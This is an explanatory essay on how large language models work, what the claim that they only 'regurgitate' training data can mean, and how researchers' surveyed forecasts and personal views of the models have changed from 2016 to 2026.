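# How researchers' views of large language models have changed since 2016, and whether the models only repeat their training data

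## What a language model does, and four things "regurgitation" can mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a language model. A program gives the model the conversation so far, uses the model's probabilities to pick the next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. In 2016 engineers used language models mostly as parts of speech-recognition and translation systems. Since then the models have become general-purpose assistants. Many researchers have changed their views of what the models can do, while others hold that the models still only repeat or rearrange their training data.

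The usual word for that sceptical view is "regurgitation". It covers at least four separate claims, and a finding can disprove one without disproving the others. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how a language model works.

### Predicting the next token

Given the prompt "The kettle is on the", a model might give "stove" a probability of 0.60, "table" 0.20 and "counter" 0.15, and spread the last 0.05 over everything else in its vocabulary (the numbers are invented). The network only computes these probabilities. A simple procedure called sampling then picks one continuation at random in proportion to them, so "stove" is picked about six times in ten. If it picks "stove", the prompt becomes "The kettle is on the stove", the network computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until sampling picks a marker for the end of the text.

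Engineers often shorten the list of candidates before the draw. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the model GPT-2, describes samples drawn by the "top-k" method, which keeps only the k most likely candidates. With k = 2, the probability of "stove" would rise to 0.75 and that of "table" to 0.25. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield different answers. OpenAI found that it took a few tries to get a good sample from GPT-2.

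The pieces of text are tokens, usually words or parts of words. A rare word such as "kettledrum" might enter as "kettle" and "drum". A list of some tens of thousands of pieces can spell out almost any word this way, including words that nobody had coined when training ended. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, managed with about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on all those before it:

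P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The network computes these probabilities from its parameters, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in large models. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the parameters. A program gives the network a passage, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the next word in the kettle sentence was "table", the penalty is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, and an adjustment that raises the probability of "table" to 0.25 lowers the penalty to 1.39. Nobody writes grammar or facts into the network, and the procedure doesn't specify how to lower the penalty. Storing passages and learning regularities that hold across many passages both lower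 it, and much of the dispute about language models is over how much of each they do.

Post-training then changes the same parameters using chosen examples of good answers, human ratings, or answers that a program can check. After this stage, the model's probabilities no longer track what text would be likely to come next on the web. "It predicts the next word" still correctly describes how the model produces output, one token at a time, but it leaves out part of how the parameters got their values.

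### Tables of counts, and why they run out

Before neural networks took over, engineers built predictors out of counts of n-grams, that is, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The smallest useful version is a bigram model, a table that records how often each word followed each other word. Suppose its entire training text is two sentences, "Ann likes tea" and "Bob likes jazz". Half the sentences start with "Ann". After "Ann" comes "likes" every time. After "likes" comes "tea" half the time and "jazz" half the time. So the table produces "Ann likes jazz" with probability 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4, though the sentence appears nowhere in its training text. "Bob likes tea" has the same probability, and so does each of the two training sentences. Half of what this trivial device puts out is new. (Whether Ann does like jazz is another matter, on which the table has no information at all.)

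If the table looks up the last two words instead of just the last one, its only entry for "Ann likes" is "tea". It can now produce only its two training sentences, and it has no entry for "Cleo likes". Longer contexts make a table more accurate where it has an entry, but they also push it towards verbatim copying and leave more prompts without an entry.

A training collection of realistic size contains almost none of the plausible long word sequences. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) used a standard collection of about 0.8 billion words. Its best single model reached a perplexity of 30 on sentences held back from training, meaning that it was on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing evenly among 30. That implies roughly 30¹⁰, or 590 trillion, plausible ten-word sequences, of which the collection can contain at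 most 0.8 billion, about one in 700,000. The estimate is crude, because stock phrases recur constantly and a better model has a lower perplexity, which shrinks the count. But every extra word multiplies the count. Even at a perplexity of only 10, there are 10²⁰ plausible twenty-word sequences, several million times the 15 trillion tokens of training text that *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives for one recent model. Apart from quotations and set phrases, most ten-word sequences that a user types have never been written before, so a pure lookup table of long contexts would have nothing to return for them.

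The traditional fix was smoothing, which sets aside some probability for sequences missing from the counts. It worked fairly well. A smoothed table of runs of up to five words, with 1.1 billion entries, scored a perplexity of 67.6 on the same collection. The network of Jozefowicz and colleagues lowered this to 30.0 with fewer parameters, and its advantage was largest on rare words, which have the lowest counts. A network computes its answer from the context, so similar contexts tend to give similar answers whether or not they appeared in the training data. Their system placed the misspelling "incerdible", which was not in its vocabulary, next to "incredible". These results rule out the picture of a machine that looks up the user's sentence in an archive and reads off what came next, though they don't prove that a network makes little use of stored text.

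### Landmarks, 2016 to 2024

The 2016 models were recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and keep a running summary of the earlier words. Their sentences were fluent but often absurd. One sample from Jozefowicz and colleagues begins "About 800 people gathered at Hever Castle on Long Beach", although Hever Castle is inland, in Kent.

In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, replaced recurrence with a design called the transformer. Its central operation is attention. For each token, the network computes how relevant every other available token is, turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. When the transformer generates text, a mask hides all later positions. Because no step has to wait for a running summary, the network can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which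 made it practical to train on far more text.

Two transformers followed in 2018. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) describes OpenAI's GPT, which learned to predict the next token in over 7,000 unpublished books and was then trained further on labelled examples of each task. Google trained BERT differently. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens in a passage, hid most of these, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. BERT is therefore not a next-token predictor, which matters when reading the older literature because many findings about "language models" from 2018 to 2020 are about BERT.

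GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. It could stay on topic for a page, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it could do a task given a description and a few examples in the prompt, without changing its parameters. They left open whether the model learns such a task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training data.

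ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a post-trained model of this line, appeared on 30 November 2022. Quanta Magazine's oral history of the field compares its arrival to an asteroid strike. The last landmark is the reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, against 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. The training method matters to the question of whether models only repeat their training data, because o1 was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successful attempts. The model therefore learns partly from text it produced itself.

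### Memorisation, generalisation and contamination

A model has memorised a training passage when it has stored the passage in a form it can reproduce. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension (2025)* lists five competing definitions of memorisation. Ways to detect it include planting a unique string in the training text and checking for it later, comparing models trained with and without a given passage, and giving a model the opening of a passage to see whether it produces the rest.

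Generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. A correct output is often consistent with both memorisation and generalisation. A model asked for 2¹⁰⁰ may return the right 31-digit number because its training text contained that line, or because it can multiply. Morris and colleagues separate the two by measuring information. They compare the number of bits needed to encode a passage using a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of language, with the number needed when the model under study can be used as well. If the passage takes 100 bits with the reference model alone and 40 with both, the 60 bits saved count as memorisation of that passage. A correct sum takes few bits to encode either way, so almost nothing counts as memorisation. For ordinary text, the reference is a larger model trained on a wider collection that includes the same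 passages. It may have memorised some of them itself, in which case the method would understate memorisation.

A language model can both memorise and generalise, so evidence that it memorises is not by itself evidence that it doesn't generalise. The same network may recite a famous speech and add two numbers whose sum was not in its training data. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* points out that memorisation can help a model generalise, because when much of the data consists of rare cases, memorising single examples helps the model handle new rare cases. Memorisation is also not simply a symptom of bad training, since models memorise passages even after engineers have removed duplicates from the training text on a massive scale.

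Finally, contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It is hard to avoid with web text because people post tests online. Brown and colleagues searched for overlaps between GPT-3's training text and its tests, and concluded that the effect on most scores was minimal. They withheld or marked the results where the effect might have been larger. A right answer to a contaminated question is weak evidence of ability because the model may have memorised it, though contamination does not prove that it did.

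### Four claims

The plainest meaning of "regurgitation" is the copying claim, that a model's output is training text reproduced verbatim or nearly so. Researchers can test this by searching the training text for the model's output. Some output does appear there. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models emit memorised passages word for word when suitably prompted. The open question is how much models copy and under what conditions. The claim that all output is copied is false if a model writes even one sentence that the training text does not contain, and "Ann likes jazz" is such a sentence.

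"Ann likes jazz" is not, however, evidence against the recombination claim, which holds that a model assembles its output from fragments seen in training, according to how often they occur together. The sentence joins "Ann likes" to "likes jazz" at exactly the rate given by the counts. A poem that nobody had written before is also evidence against the copying claim only. The recombination claim needs the condition about frequency because without it the claim would be true of Shakespeare and anyone else who writes English sentences using words that others have used.

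Problems where word statistics favour one answer and logic favours another can help show whether a model is only recombining its training data. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a case that supported the sceptics. BERT had come close to human performance on a test that asks which of two statements is consistent with an argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the correct choice. When they altered the questions so that these cues no longer worked, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing. BERT dates from 2018, and later models need their own tests. Researchers can also examine a network's internal computations directly to see whether it does anything beyond word association.

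The retrieval claim is that models solve problems by recalling and adapting similar solved problems, and fail when there are none. A model that works this way could still give fluent, new and often correct answers, much as a student can pass an exam by having worked through past papers. Researchers can test the claim with problems altered so that the remembered solution gives the wrong answer, or with problems that nobody had solved when training ended. Contamination can spoil either kind of test. The claim can be proved wrong only if its proponents specify beforehand how similar a solved problem has to be, because they could find something similar to almost any problem in trillions of tokens of training data.

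The meaning claim holds that models handle the form of language without access to what it means. Bender, Gebru and colleagues made this claim in 2021 when they coined "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together linguistic forms without reference to meaning. Observation can settle only part of the question, because the answer also depends on how meaning is defined. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle, which people know from having bodies and which a text-trained model has never felt. If understanding the word requires the sensation, such a model fails by definition, whatever it writes. Other researchers locate meaning in a concept's role among other concepts, and on that account tests and inspection of a model's internals do count as evidence. Mitchell and Krakauer concede that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition that would decide between the two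 accounts. Even if a model worked out unfamiliar problems by a general rule, contrary to the copying, recombination and retrieval claims, a critic who ties meaning to bodily experience could consistently deny that it understands any words.

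## What surveys of researchers show, 2016 to 2026

No published survey appears to have asked researchers whether language models merely repeat their training data. Survey teams have instead asked when machines will outdo people at every task, when they will manage particular tasks such as writing a school essay, whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language, and whether present methods can lead to human-level AI. The forecasts about every task form the longest series, but they are only a rough guide to views of language models. A researcher could expect human-level machines by 2040 because she expects another invention to replace language models, and still believe that every model in use today only recombines its training data.

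### Forecasts of machines that can do every task

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round of that series. In May and June 2016, the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The survey asked when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Their combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine.

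That single date combines many respondents' answers. Some respondents named the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave its chance of arriving within set numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If three people's curves are at 90%, 50% and 10% in some year, the average is 50% and that year becomes the forecast, although only one of the three would have named it. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The fitted curves also always reach 100% eventually, so they cannot properly represent a sceptic who thinks HLMI may never come.

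Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the survey in late 2019 with authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. Of 2,652 people, 524 (20%) replied, and 296 gave usable forecasts. Their date was 2060, but they were forecasting an easier target, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier target should bring an earlier date, so these forecasts show no sign that expectations had risen since 2016.

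The same team wrote again to the 352 people who had replied in 2016, using the original definition, and could match 49 people's new answers to their old ones. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. If anything, they had become more cautious, but with so few people the shift isn't statistically significant. To the team's knowledge, nobody had asked the same researchers for such a forecast twice before.

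AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran three more surveys using the 2016 definition of HLMI. In 2022, 738 people replied, and their date for HLMI was about 2060. In 2023, 2,778 people replied, and their date was 2047 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this was 13 years earlier than the 2022 date. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. An article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. These respondents' date for HLMI was 2042.

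| Survey taken in | Researchers invited | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors, 2015 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2018 | 524 (20%), 296 analysed | 2060 (easier definition) | – |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2021 | 738 (about 17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading venues, 2022 | 2,778 (about 15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
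| 2024 | Authors at six leading venues, 2023 | 2,052 (10%), 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 2098 |

The last column comes from a differently worded question, which asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues call this logically similar to the HLMI question, yet its date was 77 years later than the HLMI date in 2016 and still 56 years later in 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that people who named years for given probabilities expected HLMI much sooner than people who gave probabilities for given years. So the dates deserve little trust. The direction of change is more informative, since both dates have moved earlier since 2022. Before that, the HLMI date stood still while the date for full automation moved 26 years further into the future.

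The forecast date for HLMI changed most between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period, which may have contributed to the change, but respondents' reasons can't be determined from the published dates. The change may also reflect a different mix of respondents, because the organisers widened the survey from two conferences to six venues in 2023.

Turnover in the field makes the whole series harder to interpret. In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. If the mix of people who publish at these conferences changes, the combined date can move without anyone changing their mind. Turnover alone would hardly explain a 13-year shift in that date in little more than a year, but the series still does not show how much individual researchers changed their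 views.

An older criticism of such forecasts is that experts predict human-level AI about the same number of years away whenever they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites work by Armstrong and Sotala, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to put it 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2024 answer of 18 years falls within that range, but the 2016 answer of 45 years was far outside it. The predicted distance shrank by more than half between the two surveys, whereas a fixed habit would have kept it constant.

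Non-response could also have biased the 2016 survey. The team left the subject out of its invitation to avoid attracting people with strong views, and afterwards looked up a random sample of non-respondents. On average, they had more citations (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6) than respondents. Neither measure predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so this bias is probably small. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's method.

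A newer gap in the sample may matter more. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. These staff may well think differently. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. If the same divide holds for HLMI, a fuller sample would have given a date earlier than 2042. The answers are also old by the field's standards, as respondents gave them when the reasoning model o1 was three months old.

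### Language and coding forecasts against what happened

The 2016 survey also collected forecasts, some of which can now be checked. Grace and colleagues described 32 narrower milestones and showed each to a random subset of respondents. The table lists the milestones closest to what language models do, with the year by which the combined forecast gave each a 50% chance of being achieved.

| Milestone, as the 2016 survey described it (shortened) | Respondents | Forecast |
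|---|---|---|
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 46 | 2023 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent speaker of both languages with no training in translation | 42 | 2024 |
| Write concise, efficient Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 36 | 2024 |
| Write a school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 42 | 2026 |
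| Give good answers to factual questions that have no definite answer | 47 | 2026 |
| Translate a newly discovered language using one text that exists in both languages | 35 | 2033 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 27 | 2049 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 45 | 2050 |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 31 | 2059 |

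No one officially decides when these milestones have been met, so dating an outcome takes some judgement. The coding forecast was too late. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained further on computer code, was writing short Python functions from written descriptions. It is less clear whether Codex met the milestone as worded. The survey required a system to write quicksort given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort sorting lists. Writing quicksort on request is an easier test. The program appears in many textbooks and web pages, so a model could pass that test by memorising it, and passing is therefore no evidence against the retrieval claim.

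ChatGPT could also write school essays from its release in November 2022, more than three years before the forecast date. In 2023 Herbold and colleagues had teachers grade argumentative essays by students and by ChatGPT, and the teachers rated ChatGPT's higher. The milestone's mention of plagiarism detectors is relevant to the copying claim because detectors look for passages that match existing text. An essay that passes them is unlikely to be a verbatim copy of anything in their archives, but it may still rearrange stock arguments about its topic (the survey's example is the whaling industry).

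The forecasts for translation and factual questions look roughly right, or even slightly optimistic. By 2024 chatbots could plausibly match an untrained bilingual in widely spoken languages, but the milestone covered most popular languages and most types of text. In 2023 chatbots answered searchable questions fluently but made up some of the answers, so it is doubtful that they were better than an expert with a search engine.

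The forecasters' largest clear error was about the Putnam, which they did not expect AI to master until 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The contest had taken place almost a year earlier and solutions were online, so the model may have been trained on them. That probably doesn't account for the whole error of about 25 years.

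The 2016 respondents' overly cautious forecasts were mostly about writing, code and mathematics. They were too optimistic about laundry, expecting a robot to fold it as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, which no robot had done by then.

Researchers' forecasts about machine writing had begun to change well before ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues repeated the bestseller question in 2019 and got an average forecast of 2034. Their averaging method gives 2059 for the 2016 answers (the original method gave 2049), so the forecast moved 25 years earlier in about three years. They suggest that transformer models such as BERT may be the reason. The forecast for HLMI hardly changed over the same period, so researchers could evidently raise their estimate of what machines would write without revising their views of machine intelligence as a whole. This is a further reason not to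 read the HLMI series as a record of opinion about language models.

More recent expert forecasts have also tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a fixed group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 2026 it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to Portfolio, the median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

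Not all forecasts were too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast from an open survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, though too low on revenue. But the survey did not sample researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes it as a way to track something like the "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities surge. Its participants probably follow AI closely and expect rapid progress.

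A median can also hide wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are a short list of famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Anyone who holds the retrieval claim should give an estimate near the low end, since these problems became famous because no problem already solved was similar enough to help.

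### Could a model trained only on text understand language?

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing concerned with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022 and included a question that bears directly on the meaning claim. Both 480 and 327 are cited as its sample size. It received 480 complete responses, but the published results use only the 327 from people who said they had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 researchers met that condition, so the results cover about 5% of them. The team advertised the survey through mailing lists, a conference and social media, and 37% of respondents had heard of it on Twitter.

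The survey asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed, strongly or weakly, with a series of statements. One was that some generative model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. The statement concerns what some possible model could do, so the result does not show that half of NLP researchers believed existing language models understood language. A person could agree with it while regarding GPT-3, the best-known model of the time, as a stochastic parrot. The 49% who disagreed took the stronger position that no amount of text and computing power would be enough, which is close to the meaning claim in its most general form.

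Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should, so part of the disagreement may be about what the word means. Agreement rose to 67% for a related statement in which the imagined model could also learn from images or from sensors and motors, so for a sizeable group the obstacle was the restriction to text. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands. Some respondents therefore thought that a model might understand language but that no written test would show it, and high benchmark scores would give them little reason to change their minds.

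The 51% also depends on who answered. Agreement was 61% among respondents in the United States and 31% among those in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body. With the right share of Americans, overall agreement might well have been below half, though that depends on the views of researchers in Asia, few of whom responded. The survey took place about six months before the release of ChatGPT. There appears to have been no later round with the same statements, so it is unknown how much agreement has changed since then.

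Another statement was that scaling up established techniques with more data and computing power, using resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed. Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, and the average guess was 47%, the widest gap in the survey between a guess and the actual result. NLP researchers who argued against faith in scale therefore had fewer opponents in their field than they supposed.

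Researchers could reject that extreme statement and still value the models, because a single important problem that scaling could not solve would make it false. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with human-like breadth of ability. At least a quarter of those who took a side must therefore have thought that the models were a real advance but that scaling alone would not be enough.

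### Judgements of current systems since 2024

Later surveys have asked about existing systems. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers, and 29% of them called current systems intelligent. On each of generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, between 54% and 59% found the systems lacking. The generalisation result is the most relevant here, because the retrieval claim amounts to saying that models generalise little. But researchers who find generalisation lacking may mean only that models generalise less well than people do, which is a much weaker claim than saying that models only adapt solutions they have seen.

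The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents in 2025. In it, 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In the AI Impacts series, the date for HLMI had just moved earlier, to 2042. The two results are compatible if researchers expect someone to find a better method before then.

The most recent survey contains the same combination of views. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. Asked about AGI, 22.3% said that it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% said that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19.4% thought current methods sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. For superintelligence,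 meaning AI well beyond the best human experts, the share who thought a breakthrough necessary was 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

The 103 people who answered Cybernews's questionnaire were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The survey's definition of AGI is still useful, because it requires a system to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. The 23 respondents who said that such a system already exists were in effect rejecting the retrieval claim, at least for the best current models. The other 80 did not necessarily accept the claim, since a model could handle unfamiliar tasks and still fall short of a well-trained person at many of them.

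## Researchers who changed their minds and researchers who did not

Surveys rarely follow the same person from one round to the next, and they seldom ask for reasons. First-hand accounts can show how one person's views changed and why. A researcher who says "I was wrong about language models" may have raised her estimate of what the models can do, or changed her view of how they work or where the approach will lead. The dispute over whether the models only repeat their training data is mostly about how they work, and fewer of the people below report changing their minds about that than about the other two questions.

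### From the transformer to ChatGPT

For an oral history published in April 2025, Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former natural language processing researchers. Several recalled being unimpressed by the transformer in 2017. R. Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, remembered his research team asking whether to look into the new design and deciding that it was "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembered a talk in which Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, stressed that nothing in the design came from insights about language, which most of the audience took as a reason to distrust it.

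Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin found the paper interesting but saw no breakthrough in it, though a student in his reading group thought it looked like a turning point. Mooney has since changed his mind only about what such models can do. He still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for processing language, but he hadn't realised that the wrong model, trained on enough data, "could do amazing things".

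Sam Bowman, then at New York University and now at the AI company Anthropic, changed his mind about how far transformers could go while helping to run a public leaderboard for language tests. He often had to check that new entries were genuine, and he noticed that more and more of them were old or simple ideas scaled up. He came to think that scale would largely determine how much transformers improved, while his colleagues assumed they wouldn't get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. He has turned out to be right about the scores, but the scores were little evidence of how the models achieved them, as BERT's reliance on cue words in one test had shown.

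Christopher Potts, who chairs the linguistics department at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that in 2020 he set out to show his group that GPT-3 had only memorised the things that impressed them. He expected it to fail his logic questions, but after repeated attempts he had to admit to the group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick". This is one of the few accounts of someone changing his view of how a model works, and it carries some weight because he was trying to show the opposite. However, he doesn't say what the questions were. If they resembled textbook exercises, GPT-3 could have adapted solutions it had seen, and his account would not refute the claim that it only retrieves its training data. Yejin Choi, now also at Stanford, found GPT-3's common-sense knowledge about two-thirds good, whereas GPT-2's had been close to worthless.

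Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania had early access too. He tried the tasks from his recent doctoral students' dissertations and concluded that he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. He called it a "career-existential crisis". For most of his colleagues, the crisis came with ChatGPT. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading conference the following week, someone asked whether that conference would be the last. Before ChatGPT came out, Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, had dismissed colleagues who expected scaling to produce general intelligence.

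Losing a research programme to a model is good evidence that the model is useful but poor evidence about how it works. Potts used to study how to tell whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion. A model that could do this would end that line of work whether it understood emotion or only compared each sentence with similar labelled ones.

A quick look at fluent text proves even less. Christiane Fellbaum, who teaches at Princeton, said a student asked her for help with a paper that had Fellbaum's name on it. ChatGPT had written it in Fellbaum's style. She said everything in it looked like something she would write, though she had ten minutes before class and did not read every line.

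### The reversals of 2023 and 2024

The most widely reported changes of mind came from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. That summer Bengio cut his own estimate from decades or longer to between five and twenty years. Hinton had believed that networks would improve as they became more like brains, but he now suspected that digital networks might already have the better way of learning, partly because identical copies can pool what each has learned. Both men changed their minds about where the technology leads and how dangerous it might be. Neither had held the view that neural networks merely repeat their data. LeCun called such warnings of danger absurd,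 according to a New York Times interview quoted at length on the blog New Savanna (2026).

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been much closer to the view that the models only repeat their training data. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he described asking GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered with a date, which he took to show that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. A year later, he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that deep thinking needed loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself, and he could not see how a network whose signals run in only one direction could produce it.

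Yet in July 2023, within days of that interview's release, Hofstadter published an essay in *The Atlantic* about a piece that GPT-4 had written in his voice. He found it vague, full of clichés and nothing like him. Unlike Fellbaum, he had read the imitation closely. His criticism is consistent with what he said in the interview, because a model may imitate a particular author badly and still do things that its critics had ruled out. But anyone who cites him as a convert should also cite the essay.

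François Chollet's response to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is the clearest case of a sceptic changing his view because of a result on his own test. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. He designed the puzzles so that memorised answers would help little. In mid-2024 he still held a nearly pure version of the retrieval claim, describing language models as large stores of small learned procedures that they fetch and apply to familiar tasks. In December 2024 o3 scored 75.7% on a private set of ARC puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen, and he called this a genuine breakthrough.

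Chollet did not withdraw his account of the earlier models. He guessed that o3 worked differently, by searching through many possible chains of reasoning before answering. He said it was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had also trained the tested version on most of the public practice puzzles, which would have taught it the format and perhaps some of the common rules. Even so, Chollet had said in advance what language models could not do, and he publicly acknowledged it when one succeeded.

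### Mathematicians with dated statements before and after

Much of the oral history depends on what people remembered up to eight years later, but Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, recorded both his earlier and later views in writing. In April 2023, he wrote twenty questions and had a graduate student put them to ChatGPT (Knuth, 2023). He thought the prose was better than 99% of what people write and "definitely not like a Markov model", the family of word-count tables that includes the bigram model, so he had already rejected the recombination claim in its simplest form. But he also caught the system confidently inventing facts. Asked how many chapters there are in Leon Uris's novel *The Haj*, it described three parts with 51 chapters, when the book has 77. He summed up the field as the study of "how to fake it" and said he would leave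 such research to others.

Less than three years later, Knuth learned that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He opens *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) with "Shock! Shock!" and says that he will have to revise his "opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days". He also credits the model with creative problem solving.

But the software had changed too. The 2023 system was a free chatbot that made up chapter counts, and Knuth's verdict on it may well have been right. Most of the people in these accounts also revised their opinion of language models in general after using a better one, so a revised opinion is not always an admission of error. Those who said that no such system could ever do a given thing have the most to retract.

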